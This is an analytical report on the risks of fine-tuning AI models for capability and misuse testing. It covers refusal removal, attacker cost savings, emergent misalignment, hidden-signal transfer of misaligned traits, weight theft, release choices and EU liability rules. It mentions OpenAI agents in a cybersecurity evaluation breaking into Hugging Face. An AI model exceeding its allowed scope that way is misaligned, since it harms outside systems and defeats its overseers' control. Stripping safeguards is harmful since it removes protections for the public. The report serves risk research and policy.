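American guidance on testing is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, encourages developers to estimate marginal risk and to consider how malicious actors could adapt a model.

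In June 2026, President Trump ordered the government to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. His administration missed its August 1 deadline for announcing the details, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). The planned review period was 30 days, which Zuckerberg considers too long given how quickly the technology changes.

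Mark Zuckerberg would prefer developers to share checkpoints with the government during training, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He also says Meta's board will decide whether new models meet safety criteria the board itself has approved. Early checkpoints could give government testers more time for fine-tuning than a review at the end of training, but the testers would still need to test the final version.

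## What risk does the fine-tuned model itself create?

Testers who imitate an attacker end up with something a real attacker would want, such as a model that never refuses or one trained to be better at hacking. Anyone who obtains it can skip the work of making it. One way to judge the danger is to ask how much that person would save:

saving = cost of making it − cost of obtaining a copy

Copying a publicly released fine-tuned model costs almost nothing, so anyone who copies one saves roughly what the fine-tuning would have cost them. Removing refusals costs very little, but capability training can cost more than a million dollars.

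### What a test leaves behind

A test produces more than one set of weights. Testers save checkpoints throughout training, and they often keep a version that doesn't refuse requests to compare with the fully trained one. They also have the training materials and a record of what worked.

| What is left | What an outsider would save | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a refusal-free model | A quick, cheap modification | Anyone with the hardware to run the model |
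| Weights of a capability-trained model | The data, the failed attempts and the final training run | Anyone with the hardware to run the model |
| Training data written by experts | Finding and paying specialists | People who can train models |
| Training environments, where a model practises tasks | Engineering work | People who can train models |
| Graders, which score the model's attempts | Engineering work and expert advice | People who can train models, and sometimes anyone who can read |
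| Know-how | Experiments that fail | People who can train models |

Marking schemes can be dangerous in themselves, because they describe what a good answer contains, and a person could learn from them without training a model. In OpenAI's test of long written answers about biological threats, Wallace and colleagues paired each question with a detailed marking scheme.

### Refusal-free models and how they spread

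Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200, so a capable attacker would save very little by downloading a tester's refusal-free copy. Someone who doesn't know how to modify a model would gain more, because they couldn't make such a copy themselves.

In practice, that person can usually already find a copy. In May 2026, the Financial Times published an investigation of altered models, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of a poison.

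The maker of one program for removing safeguards told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Even if these claims are accurate, they don't show how many people downloaded the models, since one person can download many and automated systems download files too. They also don't show what anyone did with the models. But they do suggest that people without technical skill can get altered models easily.

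The same person claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version", meaning one that no longer refuses. If he is right, a tester who publishes a refusal-free copy of a popular model may only make such a copy available a few hours earlier.

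The tester's copy could still matter if it were better than other modified copies, because careless modification can damage a model. It could also matter for very large models, which few hobbyists have the equipment to modify. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that most people can run only small open-weight models on their own machines, although an attacker with money can rent larger ones.

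Hosting sites also affect how far altered models spread. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) studies how mistakes by distributors, developers, and governments might contribute to a terrorist attack.

### What expensive training hands over

Capability training costs far more than removing a model's refusals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing team spends $500 on removing refusals and $1.5 million on capability training: $400,000 for expert data, $200,000 for environments and graders, $600,000 for experiments that mostly fail, and $300,000 for the final training run.

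If the team publishes the trained weights, an attacker can download the result of $1.5 million of work, whereas publishing only the refusal-free version saves the attacker $500.

The comparison changes if better open-weight models keep appearing and the attacker wants to train each one. Data, environments and know-how carry over from one model to the next, but the finished weights don't. Here is what three attackers would spend on three successive models:

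| What the attacker starts with | First model | Second model | Third model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $2.1 million |
| The trained weights only | $0 | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Everything except the weights | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.9 million |

The weights save this attacker $0.3 million over the three models, while the training materials (data, tools and know-how) save $1.2 million. A skilled group that plans to keep up with new releases would therefore prefer the training materials. A beginner who can't train a model would want the weights.

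The example probably understates the long-term value of the weights. An attacker could use the trained model to write training data for the next model, which would replace some of the expert data. How well that works depends on the quality of the data the model writes.

### When the training gained little

A fine-tuned model may be worth less to an attacker than the tester spent on it. It saves the attacker only what it would otherwise cost to get the same ability, and there may be a cheaper way to do that than repeating the tester's work.

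In the gpt-oss study, for example, cybersecurity training barely improved the model, so a thief who stole that version would have gained little over what anyone could download for free. Most of the improvement in the biology version came from changes that an attacker could make cheaply. On this evidence, publishing the two versions would have saved attackers much less than the study's seven-figure budget.

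Other researchers have achieved larger gains from cybersecurity training. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 486 successful attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. Across three benchmarks combined, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. About half of the additional successes were on high-school challenges, where the rate rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. On university-level challenges, it rose from 4.7% to 10.4%.

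These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Qwen3 is a smaller model, and Zhuo, Wang and colleagues measured how often a single attempt succeeded, whereas OpenAI measured how often at least one of twelve attempts did. Training that makes a model more reliable can raise the single-attempt rate a lot and the twelve-attempt rate only slightly.

Even a real improvement can lose its value quickly. In August 2025, the trained Qwen3 model solved 17.5% of the challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark. In November 2026, *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a general-purpose open-weight model, scored 97.5% with software that coordinates several copies of it. Some of the difference comes from that software. GLM-5.2 also needs far more powerful hardware, but an attacker who can run it has no reason to use the older specialist model.

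Expert data on biology may stay useful longer than data on hacking. Newer models will learn to program better whether or not anyone trains them to hack, but they won't necessarily learn unpublished laboratory know-how. A dataset that contains such know-how could help train many later models.

### Specialist models built for legitimate work

A company or university can also save attackers the same effort by publishing a model it trained for ordinary science or security work, since that training can add dangerous capabilities too. Because the developers weren't trying to imitate an attacker, they may not think to test what one could do with the model.

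Zhuo, Wang and colleagues at Monash University and Amazon Web Services, for example, built CTF-Dojo to help developers find and repair weaknesses in their own software. They acknowledge that others could use the same methods for attacks, and that their work lowers "the technical barrier to training powerful cybersecurity agents". They promise to release their source code and data-processing pipeline under an open-source licence.

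That release could save an attacker more time than the trained weights would. CTF-Dojo contains 658 challenges, and setting one up by hand can take an expert up to an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 16 working weeks to set them all up. The pipeline does it in minutes, and anyone could use the result to train a model newer than Qwen3. Defenders would save just as much time.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) also reduces the cost, by generating training examples from published solutions without running the challenges. According to the comparison by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, its 32-billion-parameter model solved 33.4% of the challenges, up from 22.0%, the same starting point as CTF-Dojo. Training it took 9,464 examples, almost 20 times as many as CTF-Dojo. Both projects made the original Qwen3 model considerably better at the contests but left it far below professional level.

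Companies publish specialist models too. Marchandon reports in *Belgium's Aikido launches cybersecurity AI model as demand for local tools grows* that the security company Aikido released an open-weight model called Altar in September 2026. Altar is a compressed and customised version of GLM-5.3, which its developer Z.ai had already trained for cybersecurity. Aikido wants to let companies check sensitive code without sending it to an outside provider. The report gives no test scores, so it is unclear whether the customisation made the model better at finding weaknesses. Compression alone would make GLM-5.3's existing skill available to people with less hardware.

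#### The biology start-up

The saving could be much larger if a biology start-up retrained the model and published the new weights, a case that METR noted was outside its review of the gpt-oss study. The start-up might have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, as well as expert staff and its own laboratory data.

Suppose the start-up spends $10 million to make the model good at troubleshooting experiments. An attacker downloads it and removes any remaining refusals for a few hundred dollars. The attacker now has a model that OpenAI's imagined attacker could not have afforded to make, even though the start-up intended no harm and the attacker did almost no work.

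Only a new test could show how dangerous the retrained version is. The start-up would be best placed to run one, but might have no experience with such tests and no reason to think its model needed one.

METR offered this as a hypothetical. Many companies would also keep such a model private, since it could be their main product. University groups may be more likely to publish their weights, because other researchers expect to be able to check and reuse their work.

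### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour the trainer never meant to change. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models on nearly 55,000 cybersecurity questions and answers. All seven became less safe against every type of attack the researchers tried. One Llama 3.1 model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. But some loss of safety is unsurprising, because the dataset deliberately includes malicious material.

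Harmless data can have a similar effect, though usually a weaker one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model gave more harmful answers after training on general-purpose instructions. A security or biology company could therefore accidentally weaken a model's refusals and release the model without noticing.

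#### Emergent misalignment

Another side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give hostile or harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, gave misaligned answers to questions outside that subject. The researchers asked 168 questions and collected eight answers to each. The model trained on medical material gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sports 27.3%.

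Other experiments have found much lower rates. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, fine-tuned models on two sets of unusual but non-malicious preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and tested them with eight open-ended questions from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.52% after the scatological training. An earlier experiment with deliberately insecure code produced a rate of 4.01%.

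The rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the models, questions and scoring rules differ. But *Position* shows that the effect doesn't require malicious training data, which makes the effect harder to interpret. A model that has learned to be malicious could score the same on these questions as one that has only been disrupted by odd training data.

The effect also varies between questions, so a tester who checks only a few could easily miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

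These experiments used models fine-tuned to study misalignment, so they don't show how often malicious fine-tuning for a capability test would cause it. Testers still have good reason to check for it, because they train models to comply with harmful requests and then give them tools such as a terminal and a browser. A model that also misbehaves in unintended ways could do damage during the test or mislead someone who later reuses it.

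The text a fine-tuned model produces may also carry a risk. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it generate number sequences. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model became misaligned too. The experiment used simple number sequences, so it is unclear how often ordinary test records would have this effect. But testers can't assume a dataset written by a misaligned model is safe to share just because they deleted everything that looks harmful.

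### Theft and accidental release

Keeping a dangerous model private protects the public only as long as it stays private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) warns that models with restricted access can leak and that others can copy or rebuild them.

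The value of stealing a fine-tuned model depends partly on whether the original model is public. Anyone can download the original gpt-oss, so a thief who stole OpenAI's fine-tuned version would gain only the fine-tuning, while stealing a refusal-free version of a closed model would save the cost of building the whole model. The refusal-free o3 that OpenAI used for comparison beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so it may have been more valuable to steal.

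Developers also train closed models for cybersecurity and sell access to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of a set of sensitive requests on tasks such as building exploits, while the general model it is based on completes 1.5%. Much of that difference is because the general model refuses more often, but OpenAI says the specialist model is also more skilled. Anyone who stole its weights would have a skilled model that rarely refuses such requests, without the monitoring that OpenAI applies to customers.

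Releasing the model by accident could have the same result as a theft. A fully fine-tuned model has the same number of weights as the original, so an employee who uploaded the wrong checkpoint might not notice until someone ran it. By then, other people could have copied it. Each extra checkpoint, and each outside partner who receives one, makes such a mistake more likely.

A model under test could also cause harm even if its weights never leave the developer's computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in its investigation that August. Nobody had stolen or published their weights. Testers who make a model better at hacking and remove its refusals need to contain its actions as well as protect its weights.

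### Do defenders need these models?

Many security experts argue that keeping capable models from the public hurts defenders more than attackers. In a July 2026 letter reported by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They wrote that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

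A published model saves money for defenders as well as attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* argues that AI could bring penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, to organisations that can't afford it. A small hospital, for example, might benefit a great deal from a model that cost someone else $1.5 million to train.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how each side uses the fine-tuned model. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues describe criminals who attack thousands of targets and need only a few successes to profit. A defender has to find and fix weaknesses before any attack succeeds, and many organisations are slow to install fixes they know about. A sudden public release could therefore help attackers first, even if defenders eventually gained as much.

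Zhuo, Ding and colleagues nevertheless think defenders must build AI that can attack, because they expect criminals to build it anyway. They propose confining such systems to audited practice networks and using the findings to train models that can only defend. Terry Yue Zhuo, the paper's first author, also led the CTF-Dojo project, whose team promised to publish its training pipeline. Publishing the pipeline is compatible with confining offensive models if the pipeline helps attackers much less than a finished model would, which depends on how easily someone can use it to train one.

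Their proposal supports making capable models for defence, but not their unrestricted release. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its cybersecurity models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse. This restriction excludes defenders who don't qualify or can't send their data to OpenAI. Aikido hopes to reach these defenders with Altar.

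The argument that these models also help defenders is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it the same day, and the repair can reach millions of computers. A model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus might also help a vaccine researcher, but the vaccine would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it.

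## What should be published, and who should have access?

A testing team can publish its scores without its methods, or its methods without the trained model. Others need enough material to check the team's conclusions, but publishing too much saves an attacker from having to repeat the team's work.

### Separate choices

| Item | What researchers, defenders and the public gain | What an attacker gains |
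|---|---|---|
| Scores | Evidence for judging a release, and a warning to defenders | A hint about which model to start with |
| Methods in outline | Some idea of whether the testers made a serious attempt | Knowledge of which approaches work |
| Code | Exact replication, and a common way to test defences | Engineering time |
| Test questions | A chance to find faulty questions and test other models | Practice material and, in some fields, dangerous facts |
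| Training data | A way to check for leaked answers | Expert material that also works on later models |
| Trained weights | Direct checks of the scores, and a tool for defence | A finished model |

Scores are the easiest results to justify publishing. Chan and colleagues report that the best model correctly answered 43.8% of the laboratory-troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. Policymakers can learn a good deal from that comparison, and it is almost no help to someone trying to grow a virus.

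Publishing training data and weights is hardest to justify when they contain expert skill in biology, because few outsiders need them and they would save an attacker the most work. Developers of biological tools don't seem to have followed this logic. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The assessment found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get.

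#### OpenAI's outline and FAR.AI's code

Wallace and colleagues considered whether their gpt-oss paper would help attackers. They decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because the paper gave only high-level details. They kept the fine-tuned weights private. The main objection is that nobody can replicate the study from an outline. If another team repeated it and got lower scores, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had better data or trained for longer. OpenAI could partly fix this by sharing the full method privately with other testers.

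FAR.AI published the code of its Safety Gap Toolkit, including two ways of removing a model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to show how fragile safeguards are, let others track the problem as models grow, and encourage developers to build stronger ones. They compare the toolkit to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems, which they credit with improving those systems' defences. Shared attacks make it harder for developers to test a defence only against weak attacks they chose themselves.

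The toolkit gives little help to people who couldn't remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can already download models altered in this way. Critics can still object that it makes removal easier for them, and that FAR.AI invites outsiders to add new attacks. Their objection would be much stronger against code that reliably gave models new skills in biology.

#### Public and restricted test questions

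The published version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) leaves out hazardous items so that other researchers can measure dangerous knowledge, and test ways of removing it, without handling the most sensitive material. Publication also let outsiders find faults. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, discovered that a model could get some questions right by choosing the longest answer.

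However, the remaining questions may be a poor measure of the knowledge that matters most. Developers can also train models on public questions. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP questions in their biology training, so the benchmark could no longer fairly test that model.

SecureBio restricts access to the Virology Capabilities Test. This keeps practical virology questions away from people who might misuse them and makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data. But most outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and developers without access can't use them to compare their models. Comparison is easier with open-weight models, because whoever holds the questions can download a model, run the test and publish the score without the developer's help.

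### Why outsiders can't check a reassuring result

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model and reports little danger, but keeps the fine-tuned model, the data and the danger threshold secret. Outsiders then can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous capabilities, the training was poor or the threshold was too high.

An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Outsiders initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A test detects a dangerous model with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then

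chance that the model is dangerous = 0.10 × (1 − d) / (0.10 × (1 − d) + 0.90)

The chance falls to about 1% if the test detects 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 8% if it detects 20%. An outsider who doesn't know which test the developer used can't tell how reassuring the announcement is.

The developer also has a reason to prefer the weak test, since finding that the model is dangerous could stop its release. Thinking Machines withheld the scores of its Inkling models that don't refuse requests, although publishing the scores would have given attackers almost no help.

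Once the weights are public, anyone can try to repeat the fine-tuning, but few groups could afford a study like OpenAI's, and any warning would come too late to stop the release. Outsiders therefore need some way to check the result before the release.

#### Confidential reviewers

A developer can show outside reviewers material that it won't publish. For instance, METR saw details of OpenAI's training data, and SecureBio's tests included the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

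The developer often controls what the public hears about an outside review, which weakens it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account, and Thinking Machines itself summarised the findings of its four outside testers. A better contract would let the developer remove only details that could help an attacker, and let the reviewers publish their overall judgement with a note of what the developer had removed.

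#### Thresholds fixed in advance

A developer can keep a threshold secret until after testing and still prove that it set the threshold beforehand. It writes the threshold in a document, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the document through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short code that would change if anyone altered even one character. The developer publishes the code before the test and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match.

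OpenAI could have done this with the "internal pre-registered thresholds" it mentioned to METR. A developer could still cheat by publishing codes for several thresholds and later revealing only the most convenient one. To prevent this, it would have to publish only one code per test and commit to a date for revealing the document. Outsiders would still have to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

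#### Supervised access for accredited evaluators

Evaluators could also test the fine-tuned model on the developer's computers. They would bring private test questions, choose the prompts and tools, read the model's answers and leave with the scores but not the weights. To find out whether the developer had trained the model badly, they would need to fine-tune it themselves.

This is the most convincing of the three remedies, but its success depends on who chooses the evaluators. A developer that selects and pays them can avoid the strictest ones, so an independent body should decide who qualifies. That body would have to check evaluators' security as well as their technical skill, because each person with access adds to the risk of a leak.

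### Structured access, step by step

Supervised testing is one form of structured access, in which vetted people use or fine-tune a model under conditions, without receiving the weights. In its post on open weights, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages:

1. Selected defenders use the model through an API, so they can find and repair weaknesses early. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
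2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The winners of a US government contest in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, meaning they can examine the model's internal workings.
4. The public uses the model through a monitored service, and the company studies how people try to misuse it.
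5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports doing so.

The company doesn't treat the stages as a fixed sequence, and a model might never reach the last one. It also warns that models must move through the stages quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

The stages are still mostly a proposal. Thinking Machines gave outside testers early access to Inkling, but according to its *Inkling* (2026), it published the full weights the day it announced the model.

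#### How hosted fine-tuning works

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers a level of access between using a model through an API and holding its weights. With a service such as Tinker, the customer sends training examples and instructions, and the provider's computers adjust the weights and store the result. The customer can then send requests to the customised model. Tinker customers can choose their own data and the formula that training tries to minimise, so they have far more control over the model than they would by writing prompts.

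Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than an ordinary API. It considers the risk lower than with public weights because the provider can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and withdraw access.

How much protection that gives depends on the details. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let the company review what customers do, with software or by hand, but don't require it to. The company may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity poses a security risk to the service or anyone else. Customers must give accurate account details and comply with sanctions law, but the terms don't describe any check on why a customer wants to fine-tune a model.

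Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless-looking training examples can also raise a model's harmful capabilities, so checking the training data would not be enough. A careful provider would also test the customised model for dangerous capabilities, at least when a customer does a large amount of training.

#### When customers can take the weights away

The provider loses control of a customised model once a customer downloads it. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how Tinker customers can export a checkpoint and run it elsewhere. Customers can also publish a checkpoint within Tinker for other customers to load.

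Thinking Machines' service terms limit downloads to certain open models and customers' modified versions of them, and exclude the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. This distinction is sensible because someone who downloads a modified version of a public model could have done the training elsewhere, whereas downloading a version of a closed model would amount to a private release of its weights. If Thinking Machines hosts a model that it considers too dangerous to publish, its safety case will depend on keeping that exclusion.

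#### Credits for safety research

Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers researchers a cheaper way to do this kind of work, with up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for each project on the safety of open-weight models. Its suggested topics include how the worst-case risk grows with an attacker's time, data and effort, and whether small training runs can predict the results of large ones.

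The second topic matters because $50,000 is at most a twentieth of the seven-figure computing budget OpenAI assumed. A grant would pay for a thorough study of cheap attacks, but researchers would have to extrapolate to expensive ones.

According to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, applicants had to submit a one-page summary, the contributors' CVs and details of their organisation. Successful applicants get up to six months of support with scheduled check-ins. The company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, whether their measurements capture what they claim to, and how easily others could use the method. Its published criteria don't include how applicants would secure a dangerous model.

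Some of the conditions fit poorly with independent testing. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires researchers to get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it. A team that found a serious danger in Inkling would therefore need its developer's permission to publish the finding. Government employees can't apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution, which rules out staff at bodies such as CAISI.

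Researchers must also openly license anything they publish or disclose to a third party. For most research, this benefits the public. But if a team showed a hazardous dataset to one trusted reviewer, the terms would seem to require a licence that let the reviewer pass it on. The company could fix this by adding an exception for dangerous material.

Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) may restrict safety researchers who download Inkling. It covers modified versions of the model and forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in order to produce prohibited content. A tester who removes Inkling's refusals and asks about biological weapons could be breaking that rule. The company can give written permission, but the policy has no general exception for safety research. Adding one would protect honest testers and make little difference to attackers, who will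 ignore the policy.

### Storing, logging and deleting test models

A tester that keeps a dangerous model private still has to protect it. The disclosure statement by Wallace and colleagues covers what OpenAI published and withheld, but not how it stored the fine-tuned weights or when it would delete them. Thinking Machines' post on Inkling doesn't cover this for its refusal-free variants either, and its grant terms set no storage or deletion rules for dangerous models that recipients make. Testers would benefit from a published standard that covered at least the following:

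- **Inventory.** The team lists every checkpoint, dataset, grader and backup, including copies held by outside partners, and names someone responsible for each.
- **Storage.** It encrypts the weights and keeps them on computers that only a few named people can reach, apart from the company's ordinary models. Exporting a copy requires approval from two people.
- **Logs.** It records who opened, copied or ran each model, and keeps the records where those people can't edit them. The model's answers need the same protection if they contain dangerous instructions.
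- **Deletion.** It sets a date when it creates each file, and removes intermediate checkpoints once it has chosen the final one.

Deleting the final model early reduces the risk of theft, but it destroys evidence that outside reviewers would need. A reasonable compromise is to keep one final checkpoint until the reviewers have finished, then delete it unless someone gives a specific reason to keep it longer. If the developer records a hash of the file when it runs the tests, reviewers can confirm that they have received the model it tested.

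Keeping the training data and code to rebuild the model later isn't necessarily safer than keeping the weights. A skilled attacker could use the data and code on newer models, as the cost example in the previous section shows. The team should therefore set a separate deletion date for them.

Testers who use a hosted service need to check its default settings. Thinking Machines' Tinker keeps a checkpoint until the customer deletes it, unless the customer sets an expiry time. If a customer leaves for any reason other than breaking the rules, the company tries to keep stored material available for 30 days. After that it may delete the material but doesn't promise to. Customers can ask for written certification that the company has destroyed their confidential information, including datasets, but the certification doesn't cover copies in routine backups.

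### Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

Developers' contracts generally make the user responsible. Thinking Machines' policy for Inkling makes users responsible for their products and for anyone they allow to use the model, and Tinker customers must compensate the company for claims that arise from their fine-tuning. These contracts settle which party pays, but they don't determine what a regulator can require, and they are of little use against an anonymous attacker.

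The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on a model's provider, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model. The European Commission tried to clarify this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, but they show how the Commission will enforce the Act.

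The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. In the wording quoted by PYMNTS, the modification must significantly change "the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The main indicator is computing power:

computing power used for the modification > 1/3 × computing power used to train the original model

#### Would a typical fine-tune meet the test?

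Inkling shows how high this threshold is. It uses 41 billion parameters at a time, and The Indian Express reports that Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six to estimate the number of calculations:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A third of that is about 3.7 × 10^24, so someone modifying Inkling would have to train it on roughly 15 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The longest fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens, which is 50,000 times fewer.

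A very expensive modification could reach the threshold. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, meeting the threshold for Inkling would take about 2.6 million processor-hours and cost about $5 million, within the seven-figure budget OpenAI imagined. Most companies that customise a model will spend far less. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes the Commission's view that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

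The threshold can be much lower when the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power went into the original model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission then uses a third of 10^23 calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. At the same assumed prices, reaching the lower threshold would cost about $46,000, which a small company could easily spend.

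#### What a modifier would have to do

Someone who modifies an ordinary model and becomes its provider must supply documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy, but only for the changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. These rules could cover the biology start-up that METR described if it did enough training, but a start-up with a small, excellent dataset might make a more dangerous model and stay well below the threshold.

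Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the one-third test applies only to outsiders, because the rules count a developer's own fine-tuning as part of the original model's life cycle. Pinsent Masons adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. An independent tester who never releases a modified model is therefore unlikely to become its provider, though publishing the weights could change that.

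Someone can also become responsible for a whole AI system, such as a product for screening job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a person whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. This depends on the system's purpose, so it could apply after very little training.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, according to EUbusiness. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

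The compute test measures how much computing power a modifier used, which can have little to do with how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes almost none by this standard. Orrick notes that computing power isn't the only criterion, so the Commission could still argue that publishing such a model significantly changed its systemic risk, though it would first have to identify the publisher.
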